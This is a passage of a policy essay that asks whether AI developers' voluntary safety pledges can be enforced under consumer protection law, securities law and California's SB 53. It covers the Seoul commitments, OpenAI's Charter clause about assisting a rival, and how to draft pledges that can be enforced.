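In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to voluntary commitments. They promised to show their compliance by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to "provide public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, with exceptions for some sensitive information.

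xAI published only a draft by the deadline. The draft covered unspecified future models, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the finished framework in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until 16 April. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. It had argued in the spring that the model was still experimental. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so it would be hard to prove that Google was late.

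It is easy to prove that xAI missed its deadline, but harder to prove that the company never intended to meet it, because the draft suggests that it made some effort. Consumers are also unlikely to have chosen Grok because they expected a framework by May.

SB 53 would now make both cases much easier, because it requires a framework and a report by the time of each release. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a developer might still argue that an experimental release doesn't count. That argument would be weak for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered to paying subscribers immediately and to free users within days.

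The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic may therefore still be partly bound, even though it dropped its own promise to pause. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could keep the Seoul promise by choosing more permissive ones.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

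OpenAI's 2018 Charter addressed the danger of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but expected the promise to apply once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

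The promise may have conflicted with OpenAI's contracts from early on. According to the *New Yorker* passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving this clause his top demand in the company's 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. He then found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this. OpenAI could still have assisted a rival in other ways, but Microsoft could have blocked a merger, the most complete form of assistance.

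In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. Yet the Charter was still on its website in June, including the clause about stepping aside. According to Tech Brew, insiders had told the *New Yorker* that the Charter no longer guided the company's behaviour. An enforcer could argue that OpenAI was advertising a promise it had already abandoned.

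The enforcer would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Proving that OpenAI had broken it would be even harder, because OpenAI alone decides which rivals are "value-aligned" and how close they are to AGI. Keeping the promise could also be illegal. An agreement between two leading developers that one will stop competing is an obvious target for an antitrust suit, so a court would be unlikely to order OpenAI to make one.

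### Likely results

The table marks each result as settled law or as a judgement about how a court would probably rule.

| Pledge | Consumer protection law | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Weak, despite some evidence of insincerity, because few customers relied on it (judgement) | A new private suit is probably too late (judgement) | The law does not penalise a breach that ended before 2026 (settled) |
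| Anthropic's pause | Weak unless executives dropped the promise before announcing it (judgement) | Dropping it in February did not make the November prospectus false (settled); earlier investors probably have no loss (judgement) | Openly changing a voluntary policy is probably not a violation (judgement) |
| Seoul commitments | A missed deadline does not by itself prove an insincere promise (settled) | Weak, because the delays had no obvious effect on share prices (judgement) | Did not apply in 2025 (settled); the same delays would now probably be violations (judgement) |
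| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Very weak, because few customers relied on it and nobody can show that the condition occurred (judgement) | Could matter if OpenAI repeated the promise in a prospectus without disclosing a contract that conflicted with it (judgement) | Probably no violation unless the promise is in OpenAI's framework (judgement) |

None of the four pledges would make an easy case, even though critics can fairly say that companies broke or abandoned most of them. California's suit over OpenAI's testing is stronger because it concerns what the company said it was already doing.

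### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If specific claims are the easiest to punish, companies have a reason to make vaguer ones or none at all. Companies have done this with environmental claims. In June 2024, Canada began requiring companies to use a recognised method to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their business. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, promptly removed the content from its website and blamed uncertainty about the law. In April 2025, Royal Bank of Canada dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the law and problems with its own measurements. Some of these withdrawals may be an improvement, since companies have the most reason to withdraw claims they cannot support.

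Other companies keep their plans but don't talk about them. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, nearly a quarter of companies with science-based emissions targets did not intend to publicise them. The survey doesn't show how many of these companies were afraid of being sued.

Research on what companies tell investors gives better evidence about liability. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

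Privacy policies have changed differently. Ryan Amos and colleagues analysed about a million of them in 2021 and found that the typical policy had doubled in length over two decades and become harder to read. New disclosure laws explain some of the growth, but a company that has to publish a policy can also protect itself by adding qualifications. Safety frameworks may develop similarly, because SB 53 now requires large developers to publish them.

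AI developers are already promising less, although there is little evidence that lawsuits are the reason. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without following Anthropic in publishing more about their risks.

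But a company that promises nothing specific gives up a way to win customers. In an experiment that Janice Tsai and colleagues published in 2011, shoppers who could see privacy ratings paid about 60 cents more for a $15 purchase from a website with better privacy. AI users sometimes respond to a company's principles too. Desmarais reported that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude after Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI signed a deal with the military instead. These users were reacting to the companies' actions rather than to a written pledge.

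Liability can also make a specific pledge more valuable. If lying carried no penalty, a careless developer could copy a careful one's safety page, and a bank or an investor would have no reason to believe either. The threat of penalties makes such copying risky. This works only if enforcers are likely to catch false claims, which is doubtful for claims about tests that outsiders never see.

### How to write an enforceable pledge

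OpenAI could have made its promise of computing power much easier to enforce. Suppose it had secured 100 million hours of chip time by July 2023. It could have written:

> We will give alignment research 20 million chip-hours by 30 June 2027, with at least 5 million each year and at least half on our newest chips. Our chief scientist will publish the total every July. We will announce any change 90 days before it takes effect and explain why.

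The yearly minimum would have let outsiders identify a breach in July 2024 instead of in 2027. The number of hours would have ended the argument over what 20% meant, and the sentence about newer chips would have stopped OpenAI from meeting the target with its oldest machines.

The annual report would probably help an enforcer most. A missed target shows only that OpenAI broke a promise, but a false report that it met the target would be a misstatement of fact, so an enforcer would not have to prove what executives intended in 2023. Naming the chief scientist would give one person a reason to check the figure and make it harder for the company to claim that nobody knew it was wrong.

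Advance notice gives customers time to leave before a change takes effect. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to publish a new version before any changes took effect, but the current policy lets it publish on the day they take effect. If a developer promised a fixed notice period, such as 90 days, changing its practice early would clearly break that promise.

Where the pledge appears also affects how it can be enforced. If it is on a sales page, it is easier to show that customers saw it and cared about it. If it is in an SB 53 framework, the state can penalise a breach without proving that the company was insincere. If it is in a customer's contract, the customer can sue for breach.

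A promise to pause also needs someone to decide when the pause begins. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. To make the promise enforceable, a developer could name a test, a score that triggers the pause and an outside organisation to run the test. Tests go out of date quickly, so that organisation would also need the power to replace them. Otherwise, the developer could technically keep its promise by using a test that no longer measures the danger.
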